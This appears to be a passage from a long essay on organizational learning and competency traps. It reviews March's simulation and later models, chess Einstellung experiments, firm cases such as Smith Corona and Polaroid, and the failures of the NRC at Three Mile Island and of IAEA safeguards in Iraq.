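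They found that the result depends on what members know at the start. In March's version, right and wrong beliefs are equally common. Chanda and colleagues made a random 15 per cent of each member's beliefs wrong, which left about 28 per cent right and 43 per cent wrong. The advantage then switched to organizations made up mostly of fast learners, as these approximate results show.

| Beliefs at the start | Final accuracy, mostly slow learners | Final accuracy, mostly fast learners |
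|---|---|---|
| As many right as wrong (March's version) | over 80% | 70% |
| 15 per cent of beliefs made wrong | 17% | 35% |

The reversal begins in the first periods. The code starts with no beliefs, so almost every member has more correct beliefs than it does, and it adopts the beliefs of the majority. When most of those are wrong, the code is wrong about 84 per cent of the facts by the end of the second period. Members then learn from a code that is mostly mistaken. They lose more of their correct beliefs the longer this continues, and it continues longest when most of them learn slowly. The reversal occurred when about 10 per cent of beliefs had been made wrong, and a smaller share was enough in larger organizations or with more facts to learn.

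Chanda and colleagues concluded that an organization whose staff know little about its task should concentrate on exploitation. The reversal in their figures supports a narrower conclusion, that slow socialization is valuable only if people's own beliefs are worth preserving. Variety doesn't help when most of it consists of errors that everyone shares. Fast learning limited the damage in the second row, but both kinds of organization there still did much worse than guessing, which would get half of the facts right.

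The objection also covers only part of March's paper, because Chanda and colleagues left turnover out of their study. March's turnover result does fit an argument for balance. When members learn fast, moderate turnover gives a more accurate code than none or a great deal. The balance in that case is between bringing in new beliefs and having time to use them.

Models differ on whether an organization should explore more when its surroundings are changing. Chanda and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Hart Posen and Daniel Levinthal in which a single decision maker chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. An even split between exploring and exploiting worked best when the odds were stable, and more exploitation worked better as they changed faster, presumably because new discoveries also go out of date. In March's model, by contrast, an organization in a changing world needs a steady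 supply of new beliefs. Instability alone is therefore not a safe reason to tell an organization to explore more.

### Why slow learners help

An exact solution of a simpler model makes the case for slow learners easier to follow. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced reality to a single fact. Suppose the code is wrong about it and only one member is right. In each period, the code learns the truth from her with probability p2. If it doesn't, she gives in to the code with probability p1, and the truth is lost. Otherwise they start the next period as before. The chance that the truth wins in the end is

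p2 / (p1 + p2 − p1·p2)

If p2 is 0.5, the chance is 91 per cent when p1 is 0.1 and only 53 per cent when p1 is 0.9. Fast learning spreads the code's beliefs whether they are right or wrong. It doesn't improve the final result when a belief is right, because everyone would have adopted it eventually, but it spreads a wrong belief to the people who could have corrected it before they can do so.

Jo's formulas also show why a mixed group does better. Suppose two members are right and p2 is again 0.5. If both have a p1 of 0.5, the truth wins 76 per cent of the time. If one has a p1 of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is the same but the truth wins 91 per cent of the time. The slow learner alone would achieve almost as much, which fits March's finding that slow learners contribute most of the improvement.

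March found that a slow-learning code does better when members learn fast, but in Jo's simpler model a faster code is always better. This is probably because Jo's model has only one fact. A member who is better informed than the code must be right about that fact, so the code can't pick up an error from her. In March's model, a member can be right about most of the facts and still pass on a mistake about another, as Ana and Ben did, and a fast code can adopt it before anyone better informed objects.

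Preserving variety also helps in models without a code. According to Chanda and colleagues, members in a 2010 model by Christina Fang and others learned directly from each other in partly separate groups, and a moderate number of links between groups gave the best results. But in a 2016 model by Kent Miller and Dirk Martignoni, where members sometimes forget what they believe, faster learning from colleagues often increases rather than reduces the variety of beliefs.

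### Newcomers and experiments

The benefit of moderate turnover has held up better than the warning against fast socialization. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005), Rodan extended the simulation using March's original program. He ran it for 200 periods at a time, both with fixed facts and with facts that had a 1 per cent chance of being redrawn in each period. In every case he tried, some turnover was better than none, but too much was harmful. When the facts were fixed, the best rate was around 1 per cent of members per period. Rodan put the average gain from the best rate at 8 per cent with fixed facts and 42 per cent with changing ones.

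Turnover also changed the effect of socialization. With almost no turnover, fast socialization made the organization less accurate, as March had found. Once turnover passed about 3 per cent a period when the facts were fixed, or 10 per cent when they changed, fast socialization made it more accurate. Newcomers were then supplying the variety, and the main task was to pass the organization's knowledge on to them before they left. So March's advice to socialize people slowly applies to organizations that few people join or leave. An office that constantly loses staff may need to train new people faster.

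Jo also solved a version with turnover and a changing reality, but only for an organization with one member. The best rate of turnover rose with the rate of change. When the member and the code both learn at a rate of 0.5, Jo's formula gives a best turnover rate of about 14 per cent a period if the fact has a 1 per cent chance of reversing, and about 26 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent. Even with the best turnover, accuracy tended to fall as change became faster. The percentages mean little for a real office, because replacing the only member replaces everyone at once. The direction of the result is more useful, because it agrees with March's and Rodan's results.

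Rodan also let members experiment by replacing a belief with a random one. Organizations often allow this only where they have no settled policy, and in the simulation that restriction removed most of the benefit. With fast socialization and fixed facts, the restriction allowed only about one in 150 attempted experiments, because the code soon contained a belief about nearly everything, and the experiments had no noticeable effect on accuracy. When the facts kept changing, only unrestricted experiments, which could overturn beliefs that everyone shared, kept the organization learning. Too many of them also did harm, because members kept replacing correct beliefs.

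A member who tried something foolish in these experiments, though, lost at most a correct belief, while an inspector who ignores a well-founded rule might let a dangerous plant keep running. Rodan's result is a reason to re-examine settled beliefs, but it does not show how freely an inspectorate should act on its doubts.

Rodan's version also helps to explain an oddity in March's paper. March defined accuracy as the share of facts that the code has right, so random guesses would score about a half, yet his chart of a changing world shows accuracy falling to 0. Rodan's version subtracts wrong beliefs from right ones, so random guesses score 0, and March's program probably did the same. If so, the fall to 0 means that the code became no more accurate than random guesses, not that it was wrong about everything.

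### Who knows better than the manual?

All of March's results depend on a generous assumption, that the organization knows which members are better informed than its code. The simulation supplies this information. Chanda and colleagues report that if the code learns from all members equally, how fast members learn no longer affects how much the organization knows. Protecting dissent doesn't improve the code unless the organization can identify the better-informed members.

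Rodan tested a more realistic failure by choosing some of the influential members for their seniority instead of their accuracy. When the facts were fixed, this did little harm at first, since longer-serving members did know more. When the facts kept changing, learning declined steadily as seniority counted for more. An organization that relied on seniority alone learned nothing in either case. Giving more weight to a member's long-term record also did harm, particularly when the facts changed quickly, because some people kept their influence after their knowledge was out of date.

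The best standard for joining the influential group was slightly below the code's own accuracy when the facts were fixed. But when the facts were changing, learning fell sharply as soon as the group admitted people who knew no more than the code did.

A sales department can apply such a standard fairly well because it soon finds out whose forecasts were right, but an organization that exists to prevent rare disasters often can't. As with the nuclear plants, managers can learn little from a clean record about whom to believe. They may rely instead on seniority or on agreement with the manual, and the latter would lead them to discount the people who could correct it. Such an organization could recruit people with different views, keep them for years and still learn very little from them.

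## What do experiments and studies of firms show?

A few minutes of practice with one method can stop people from noticing an easier one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In a typical puzzle, three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it once into the 21-unit jar and twice into the 3-unit jar. Luchins began with five puzzles that this method solves.

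The next two puzzles could be solved by either the long method or a shortcut. If the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, the long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but it is easier to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. More than 80 per cent of participants missed the shortcut, according to a review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008). Another puzzle had only the short solution. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, while filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3 gives 25. Sixty-four per cent of those who had practised the long method failed to solve it, compared with 5 per cent of a control group who had skipped the introductory puzzles.

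Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It is closer to the law of the instrument than to a competency trap, because anyone who hears about the shortcut can use it straight away without practice.

### A familiar checkmate

Luchins's participants were not experts in water-jar problems. Bilalić and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to people with years of experience, using a chess position that White could win in two ways. One way took five moves and used smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square. The other was less familiar and took three moves. The researchers asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time.

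Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position, but with one bishop on a different square so that smothered mate no longer worked. Another 24 weaker players saw only this second position. Chess ratings have an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, which makes the groups easy to compare.

| Players (number) | Average rating | Found the three-move win with smothered mate available | Found it without smothered mate |
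|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters (6) | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter win found it when smothered mate was no longer possible, so they all had the knowledge they needed. When smothered mate was possible, masters did about as well as class B players did without it, although the masters were about three standard deviations more skilled. The groups were small, but a second experiment with 36 other experts produced a gap of similar size. In four positions, each with a familiar-looking move and a better one, the strongest group found the better move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate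 masters 35 per cent. The weaker players, who saw versions without the familiar solution, scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent.

Experts also underestimated the effect. The researchers showed 12 of them both solutions to the first position and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the real figures were 18 per cent and zero.

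### What the players were looking at

All of the players said that they had looked for a shorter solution than the first one they saw, and eye tracking helps to explain why they often failed to find it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that the first idea directs a player's attention towards information that fits it, even while the player believes they are looking for alternatives. In a popular account of the eye-tracking work, Bilalic and McLeod (2014) write that one player replied "No, it is impossible" when told that the faster win had been there all along.

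Stopping early probably also contributed. In the first experiment, candidate masters typically spent about eight seconds looking for a shorter win before settling for smothered mate. When smothered mate was not possible, they took two minutes on average to find the three-move win. Bilalić and colleagues reject differences in effort as an explanation, because players who found the better solution searched no longer than those who missed it. But that comparison does not show that the weaker experts searched for long enough. They already had a winning move, and people with a satisfactory result do not search for long, as the theory of organizational search predicts.

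If so, a bad result should help break the fixation. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested this with 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best available. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. But only one position had a good familiar move, so other differences between the positions could partly explain the contrast.

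In one position used by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13 per cent of candidate masters found the right move, the worst result in their second experiment. Players can presumably reject a blunder only if they see the reply that refutes it. An inspectorate faces the same difficulty if it learns only many years later, or never, about the faults it missed.

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can miss others. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a similar bias in attention may contribute to this problem, although researchers disagree about the cause.

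People can also keep rejecting a method after the reason for rejecting it no longer applies. For a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in a particular line of play. The players saw a position in which a standard plan worked, and another in which a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. In the last position the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players considered the plan and rejected it.

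### Does more expertise help?

Within chess, greater expertise weakened the fixation. In the first experiment, each additional 100 rating points multiplied a player's odds of finding the shorter win by 3.67. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that more expertise, rather than less, is the way to avoid inflexibility.

This conclusion is hard to apply to an organization in a competency trap, because the organization's skill is concentrated in the old routine, whereas a grandmaster's covers both the familiar solution and the better one. Studies of people who apply their expertise to a related task are more relevant, and Bilalić and colleagues describe several. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules, although they still played better overall. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when their knowledge suggested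 the wrong answers.

Another of these studies found that bartenders and waitresses were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, but a more controlled replication found the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues argue that none of these studies tested experts in their own field. That is a fair objection to citing the studies as evidence that experts are inflexible in general. The objection matters less for an organization whose problem has changed, because it may no longer be working in its old field.

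### Success before deregulation

Deregulation is a natural test of whether firms adapt, because it changes the conditions in which their established strategies worked. In *The Paradox of Success* (2000), Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith studied US airlines and trucking companies over a decade that included deregulation. Companies with better results beforehand were more likely to keep their old strategies afterwards, and keeping them led to worse performance.

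The archival data show what the companies did but not what their managers were thinking. In a laboratory follow-up, participants ran a simulated business and then faced a radical change in its market. As with the companies, those who had been more successful changed their strategies less. They were more satisfied with their past results, more confident that their strategy was correct and less likely to seek information from critics. They also set higher goals, so low ambition does not explain their persistence.

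Participants in a short simulation have little time to become highly skilled, so the laboratory results support an explanation based on confidence more than one based on practice. A company that has used the same strategy for twenty years may be affected by both, and the airline and trucking data cannot separate the two.

### Smith Corona

Smith Corona sold about half of all typewriters in the United States in 1980 and employed more than 4,000 people. It closed in 2001. In *Trying to Become a Different Type of Company*, Danneels (2010) reconstructed the firm's decline from interviews with 17 senior managers and directors, and from about 7,000 pages of press articles, company filings and industry data.

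The company had already survived one difficult change. In 1976 it opened an electronics laboratory in Connecticut, far from its factory in New York State, and hired electrical engineers. Its first electronic typewriter, launched in 1980, cost $25 million to develop and introduce, about an eighth of that year's sales, and was hard to manufacture. Electronic typewriters did not succeed until 1986, but by 1988 the company's operating margin had reached 19.5 per cent. If managers had judged electronics on its first few years, they would have made the same mistake as the invented office that gave up routine B after three uses.

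By then Smith Corona had stopped exploring new technology. It began to lose money in 1981, and in 1982 it closed the Connecticut laboratory and moved research next to the factory. Almost all later research went into refining typewriters and word processors or making them cheaper. Smith Corona shut its main site for exploration during a run of losses, although in theory an organization searches for alternatives when its results fall below target.

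The company's engineers remained good at typewriters while personal computers became cheaper and easier to use. Its word processors cost about a third as much as a computer, and managers thought most customers needed nothing more. They treated the computer as an overpriced machine for typing. In 1990 the company publicized a survey of computer owners to support this view. But when Danneels asked the marketing chief about the survey, he learned that only 10 per cent of the owners used their computers for word processing alone.

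From 1989, Smith Corona tried to sell other office products, including electronic dictionaries, fax machines, laminators, telephones and furniture. It bought most of them from other manufacturers and put its own name on them. A line of personal computers developed with Acer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, lasted nine months. In 1995, products other than typewriters, word processors and their supplies brought in $11.8 million, or 6 per cent of sales.

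Smith Corona's managers expected people who trusted its typewriters to trust the same name on a computer. Danneels argues that customers associated the name too closely with typewriters for this to work. He points out, among other evidence, that the computers failed although reviewers had liked them, and that the directors looked for a buyer who valued the brand but didn't find one.

Lack of skill, the business model and managers' beliefs all contributed to the failure. The company had no distinctive technology for improving the products it bought in. It also depended on ribbons and other supplies, which had high profit margins and made up more than 30 per cent of sales in its last few years. One former vice-president recalled a reluctance to give that business up. Managers' beliefs explain the most, because they show why the company did not build new skills when it had the chance. Danneels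 found that it could have borrowed money to do so. Managers thought the company's famous brand and their good understanding of its customers were enough.

Managers did abandon one mistaken belief, that they could count on their relationships with thousands of small office-supply shops, as large chains drove the shops out of business. The shops' closures were hard to misread, whereas a failed product could have many causes, and managers could blame competitors' prices instead of the brand. The chief executive also discouraged disagreement. One director who argued that computers were the future remembered him yelling in response.

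Smith Corona is only a partial example of a competency trap, because it is unclear what better routine the company neglected. Even 15 years later, a former chief operating officer could not tell Danneels what new idea more research should have produced. Danneels doubts that investors or the public would have benefited from paying to save the company. The best evidence for a trap comes from the 1980s, when the company's engineers kept getting better at typewriters and got almost no practice with anything else.

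### Polaroid

Polaroid kept exploring digital imaging but still failed to adapt. Its main business was instant photography, and its skills were in making the film and cameras for it. In *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti describe how the company began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s and hired outside specialists. By 1989 it was spending about 42 per cent of its research budget on digital imaging. It had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992 but did not sell one until 1996.

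Polaroid had long made its profits from film and treated cameras mainly as a way to sell more of it. A digital camera needed no film, so senior managers saw little reason to sell one. They were more willing to support Helios, a medical imaging system that used a special film and so could bring repeat sales.

A lack of technical skill therefore explains little of the delay. Polaroid did lack practice making consumer electronics quickly and cheaply, which fits the theory of the competency trap. But it lacked that practice largely because managers did not believe the business would be profitable. Danneels attributes Polaroid's difficulties to an obsolete business model, while *Incumbent Capability Enhancement in Response to Radical Innovations* (2018) attributes them to executives' "cognitive inertia". The two explanations are hard to separate because the old business model survived as a belief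 about where profits come from.

The case also shows that spending on exploration may not predict whether an organization will change. Polaroid's researchers explored digital imaging thoroughly, but the executives who chose the company's products judged the researchers' work by how much film it would sell.

### The same skill can help and hinder

A skill can be valuable in one project and a handicap in another, even within the same company. In *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (1992), Dorothy Leonard-Barton examined 20 projects to develop new products or processes at five companies, including Ford and Hewlett-Packard. She called a capability that gets in the way a "core rigidity". Her definition of a capability included employees' knowledge, equipment, management systems and values.

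At companies where design engineers had the highest status, this helped attract talented engineers, but it also made it easier for them to disregard what marketing or manufacturing staff told them. Disregarding those staff was harmless when a project depended mainly on good engineering, but it caused trouble when the engineers needed information that only those departments had.

Smith Corona's brand also both helped and hindered the company. It helped sell electronic typewriters and word processors to people who knew the company's older machines, but made its computers less convincing. Giving up the brand would have damaged the business that still worked. A company with a core rigidity often has the same problem, because it cannot discard the skill that hinders a new project without harming older projects that rely on it.

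### Evidence from many firms

Case studies can trace how a firm gets stuck, but they cannot show whether firms generally do better when they explore more. Juha Uotila and three colleagues studied this question in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance* (2009), using data on 279 large US manufacturers. They counted words in news reports about each firm, treating words such as "search" and "experiment" as signs of exploration and words such as "efficiency" and "implementation" as signs of exploitation. A firm whose reports contained 30 exploration words and 70 exploitation words would have an exploration score of 0.3.

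They then compared these scores with Tobin's q, a firm's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. Firms with intermediate scores tended to have the highest values. Exploration was more beneficial in industries that spent heavily on research. March's argument for balance therefore has some support outside his simulation, and that support doesn't come only from firms chosen because they had failed.

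The measure is rough, though. News reports reflect what journalists find interesting and what companies choose to announce. A firm can talk about innovation while changing little, and a patient effort to learn a new method may never make the news. Market value also depends on investors' expectations, so a high value could partly reflect their enthusiasm for firms that appear innovative.

Even a perfect measure of exploration would not identify a competency trap, because it would not show how well a neglected method would have worked with practice.

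### Which routine was better?

Danneels chose Smith Corona partly because it failed, reasoning that a once successful firm's failure can be more informative than a success. Choosing a failed firm is a reasonable way to study how a decline happens, but it doesn't show how often companies with similar habits survive. Danneels points out that Smith Corona prospered for about a century by concentrating on typewriters, so a researcher who studied it in 1960 might have praised the focus that looked like rigidity in 1995.

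Intel, by contrast, switched in time from making memory chips to making microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Robert Burgelman's studies from the early 1990s describe an internal rule that gave factory space to the products with the highest profit margins. As Japanese competition cut the margins on memory chips, the rule moved production towards microprocessors before senior managers decided, in the mid-1980s, to leave the main part of the memory business. Intel therefore already had experience in the microprocessor business when it made that decision.

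The rule worked because the new product was already profitable. It would not have helped with a product that lost money for several years before improving, as Smith Corona's electronic typewriters did.

The case of Corticeira Amorim, a Portuguese company and the world's largest producer of cork stoppers, is a reason not to assume that the newer method is always better. According to *Incumbent Capability Enhancement in Response to Radical Innovations*, the cork industry long blamed winemakers for a musty taste in some bottles, until a chemist identified the compound responsible in 1981. Plastic stoppers and aluminium screw caps avoided the problem and were usually cheaper. Cork's share of the market fell from about 97 per cent in 1990 to 70 per cent a decade later, and in 2002 some Californian winemakers took part in a mock funeral for cork in New York.

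In 2002, the cork industry showed most of the signs of a competency trap. It had centuries of experience with one technology, it had denied a serious fault, and it was losing customers to newer products. But Amorim recovered by improving the cork business it already knew. Although the company had been wrong to deny the fault, its decision to stay with cork was sound. If it had failed, researchers would probably cite the same decision as an example of rigidity.

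## Have safety regulators been caught in this way?

Smith Corona's managers misread their sales figures, but they had new ones every year. A regulator that exists to prevent rare disasters may wait decades for an event that shows whether its methods work, and a clean record is weak evidence in the meantime. Such a regulator should therefore be among the organizations most at risk of competency traps.

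Two oversight bodies that failed publicly are possible examples of a competency trap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had licensed the reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, regularly inspected Iraq before 1991 without finding its weapons programme. Both bodies were good at a demanding routine and missed something outside it, but it is harder to tell whether they missed it because of that skill.

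### Large pipes and small leaks

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling water. In the 1970s US regulators concentrated on one way of losing that water, a sudden break in the largest pipe of the cooling system. Critics of nuclear power doubted that the emergency pumps would refill the reactor in time. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, held long public hearings on the question in 1972 and 1973, then wrote detailed rules on how manufacturers had to calculate the outcome of such a break. Regulators, manufacturers and government laboratories became practised at this calculation.

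The accident at Three Mile Island began with a much smaller leak. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for more than two hours while cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

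Emergency pumps started automatically. But the operators saw water rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and concluded that the system had too much water. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency flow. In fact, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank. The water level in the reactor then fell until much of the core was uncovered and overheated.

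President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it put much of the responsibility on those who had trained and regulated them. Regulators and industry had thoroughly studied the worst possible equipment failure, then assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could cope with anything less.

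The Kemeny Commission thought this was a mistake, because a small leak is a different kind of problem. A large break leaves no time for people to act, so the equipment has to respond by itself, but a small leak develops slowly, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening. The NRC had paid little attention to operators. It set no minimum level of education for them, and a candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing exam and still pass on the average mark. During the first minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones.

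The commission found several earlier warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power, and the core was not damaged. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote 13 months before Three Mile Island that the same mistake could be very serious in other conditions. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it did not. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, had separately worked out why the water level could mislead. The NRC received his analysis, and one of its officials made a similar point in January 1978, but the agency did not alert the plants.

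GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the US Congress's auditors of eight investigations, gives a similar account. The NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies that led to the accident, but had not considered most of them important given its strategy.

### Why the NRC did not act on the warnings

Weak legal powers explain little of this. The NRC licensed operators and approved plant designs before the accident, and by the end of 1980 it had used those powers to tell plants to install a reliable indicator of the valve's position, put a technical adviser on every shift and review the layout of their control rooms. A tight budget cannot explain why the NRC failed to pass on the warnings, since a letter to the plants would have cost almost nothing. It might explain why the NRC had few specialists in training or control room design.

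Political pressure is a more plausible explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Kemeny Commission found that some of the promotional attitude had survived in the NRC, which sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Opponents of nuclear power also influenced what the regulators studied. They had fought over large breaks at the hearings, so regulators had to become good at analysing them to answer their critics.

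The NRC might also have made a reasonable judgement about which risk was larger. A large break leaves the least time to respond, which is a good reason to study it first. But in 1975 the government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that, on the study's figures, people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor-years that US plants had already run. The NRC had some reason to distrust those figures. A review group had reported in 1978 that the study understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the group had also recommended using the study's methods more widely.

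Skill in analysing large breaks probably did some harm, because it made a small leak look like an easier version of a problem the experts had already solved. That is closer to the law of the instrument, or to the chess players who fixed on smothered mate, than to a competency trap. The most urgent correction was an instruction about when to leave the pumps running. Writing it did not require years of practice, and Michelson had understood the problem without belonging to the NRC.

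The NRC's neglect of operators fits the theory of the competency trap better. Judging whether a crew can diagnose a confusing fault takes different expertise from calculating how fast a pipe empties, and an agency of engineers would have judged crews badly at first. But the commission's findings contain no sign that the NRC tried, got poor results and went back to its calculations.

In March's simulation, an organization learns only if it can identify the people who know better than its manual. This helps explain some of what changed afterwards. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC collected a great deal of information from operating plants but had no systematic way of looking for patterns in it. The agency set up an office to do this and made Michelson its first director. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate plants and improve training.

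### Accounting for declared material

The IAEA's routine was a form of auditing. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections called safeguards. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain that the diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement saw obtaining nuclear material as the main obstacle to building a bomb. The drafters therefore concentrated on measuring stocks and detecting losses in time.

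Each state declares its material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts at agreed points in each plant. The basic calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 89 left at the end. One kilogram is unaccounted for. Inspectors then have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap, which takes careful weighing, chemical analysis and statistics. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, the amount from which it estimates someone might be able to make a first bomb.

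The method worked well for its purpose. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, no state has diverted a significant amount of declared material under one of these agreements. But the calculation covers only declared material. If a state mines its own uranium and processes it in a secret building, the accounts for its declared plants can still balance perfectly. Inspectors call a declaration "correct" if everything in it is accounted for and "complete" if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA was very good at checking for correctness but hardly checked for completeness.

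### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq declared a few facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre, including two research reactors and a small fuel laboratory. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that inspectors visited twice a year and that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq. Its inspectors then found that Iraqi scientists had been separating plutonium and developing ways to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq also had larger plants elsewhere, some of them unfinished.

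The standard agreement did not cover much of this. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it did not have to report, because the material was not yet pure enough to count. It could make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without telling anyone, because no nuclear material was involved. Countries that sold it specialized equipment had no duty to inform the IAEA. Iraq was not firmly obliged to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could legally keep some of its largest projects secret while it built them.

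But the IAEA did not use all its powers. The agreement gave it the right and the obligation to make sure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. It could request a special inspection of an undeclared place, but its officials came to see this as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. It could also recheck a plant's design after the plant opened, but rarely did. Rosenthal and colleagues say undeclared material received little attention because of both the text of the agreement and the way the IAEA applied it.

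Accounts differ on whether inspectors could have used newspapers and other public sources. CBRNE Central, a trade publication, reports that inspectors were not permitted to consider them. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA could have used such sources but did not review them systematically, perhaps because its staff assumed that national intelligence services would share evidence of any secret programme. The services did not do so, even while they were intercepting Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment in the year before the war.

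Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector responsible for Iraq, had pointed out the problem ten years earlier. In 1981 he resigned and told a US Senate committee that inspectors there could see only what Iraq chose to declare and had to disregard signs of anything else. An organization can therefore keep a routine even when some of its staff see what it misses.

Politics and money helped keep the routine narrow. The member states that govern the IAEA had disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and the agreement was a compromise. Rosenthal and colleagues add that the drafters had to limit what inspectors covered to keep the system affordable and technically sound. The limit was reasonable in 1970, when enriching uranium was very expensive, but became less so as the technology spread. The IAEA's budget had also barely grown in real terms since the mid-1980s, so any search for undeclared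 plants would have taken inspectors away from declared ones.

### New methods and new powers

In Iraq after the war, the IAEA learned several new ways of working. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the samples to laboratories that could identify individual particles of nuclear material, a technique that only intelligence services had used before. They accepted tips from governments about where to look. Analysts began to study a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one plant at a time. The IAEA also recruited people who knew about centrifuges, weapon design and information analysis.

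Old search habits persisted for a while, even outside the IAEA. Before leaving for Iraq, the first team received a briefing on a suspicious site at Tarmiya, with advice to look for centrifuges. But the plant used electromagnetic separation, in which magnets sort atoms by weight.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a project to find better methods and work out which of them required new law. PNNL, a US government laboratory, recorded an oral history in which people discuss the programme's creation. One of them had started his career in statistics for nuclear material accountancy, so training in the old method evidently did not stop everyone from taking an interest in new ones. The IAEA divides the resulting measures into those possible under existing agreements and those that need further legal authority. The existing agreements allowed more than the IAEA had been doing. In 1992 its governing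 board changed the rules so that states would report the design of new plants earlier, and in 1995 the board accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access.

The further authority came in a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. States that accept it have to report on activities throughout the nuclear industry, including waste, the manufacture of listed equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared site, and can seek access elsewhere if a state's information seems inconsistent. The negotiators reached agreement partly by limiting what states must report. States have to report exports of specified equipment but need not routinely report imports, and the lists exclude goods that also have non-nuclear uses.

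### Separating skill from mandate

The IAEA gained its new methods and powers at different times and used them in different combinations in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. Comparing these cases can help show which mattered more.

| Inspections | Access | Methods | Signs of undeclared activity found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Agreed points in declared facilities | Accounting | No |
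| North Korea, 1992–93 | Standard agreement, without the later protocol | Accounting, swipe samples, satellite images | Yes |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Standard agreement, plus access the state volunteered | Accounting, environmental sampling, interviews | Yes |
| Iraq from 1991 | Security Council powers | Swipe samples, intelligence, documents | Yes |

North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Swipe samples and samples of the plutonium indicated several batches. The United States then supplied satellite images of two buildings that appeared to hold hidden waste. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA's board was essentially "stunned to silence" when the agency presented these images. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board reported the country to the Security Council.

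The IAEA achieved this with the same type of agreement it had in Iraq, so the agreement cannot fully explain the earlier failure. But North Korea was an easier case. The suspicious activities took place at or beside declared facilities, and another government had pointed the inspectors to the right buildings. The recent shock of Iraq had also made the IAEA's members more willing to support a confrontation.

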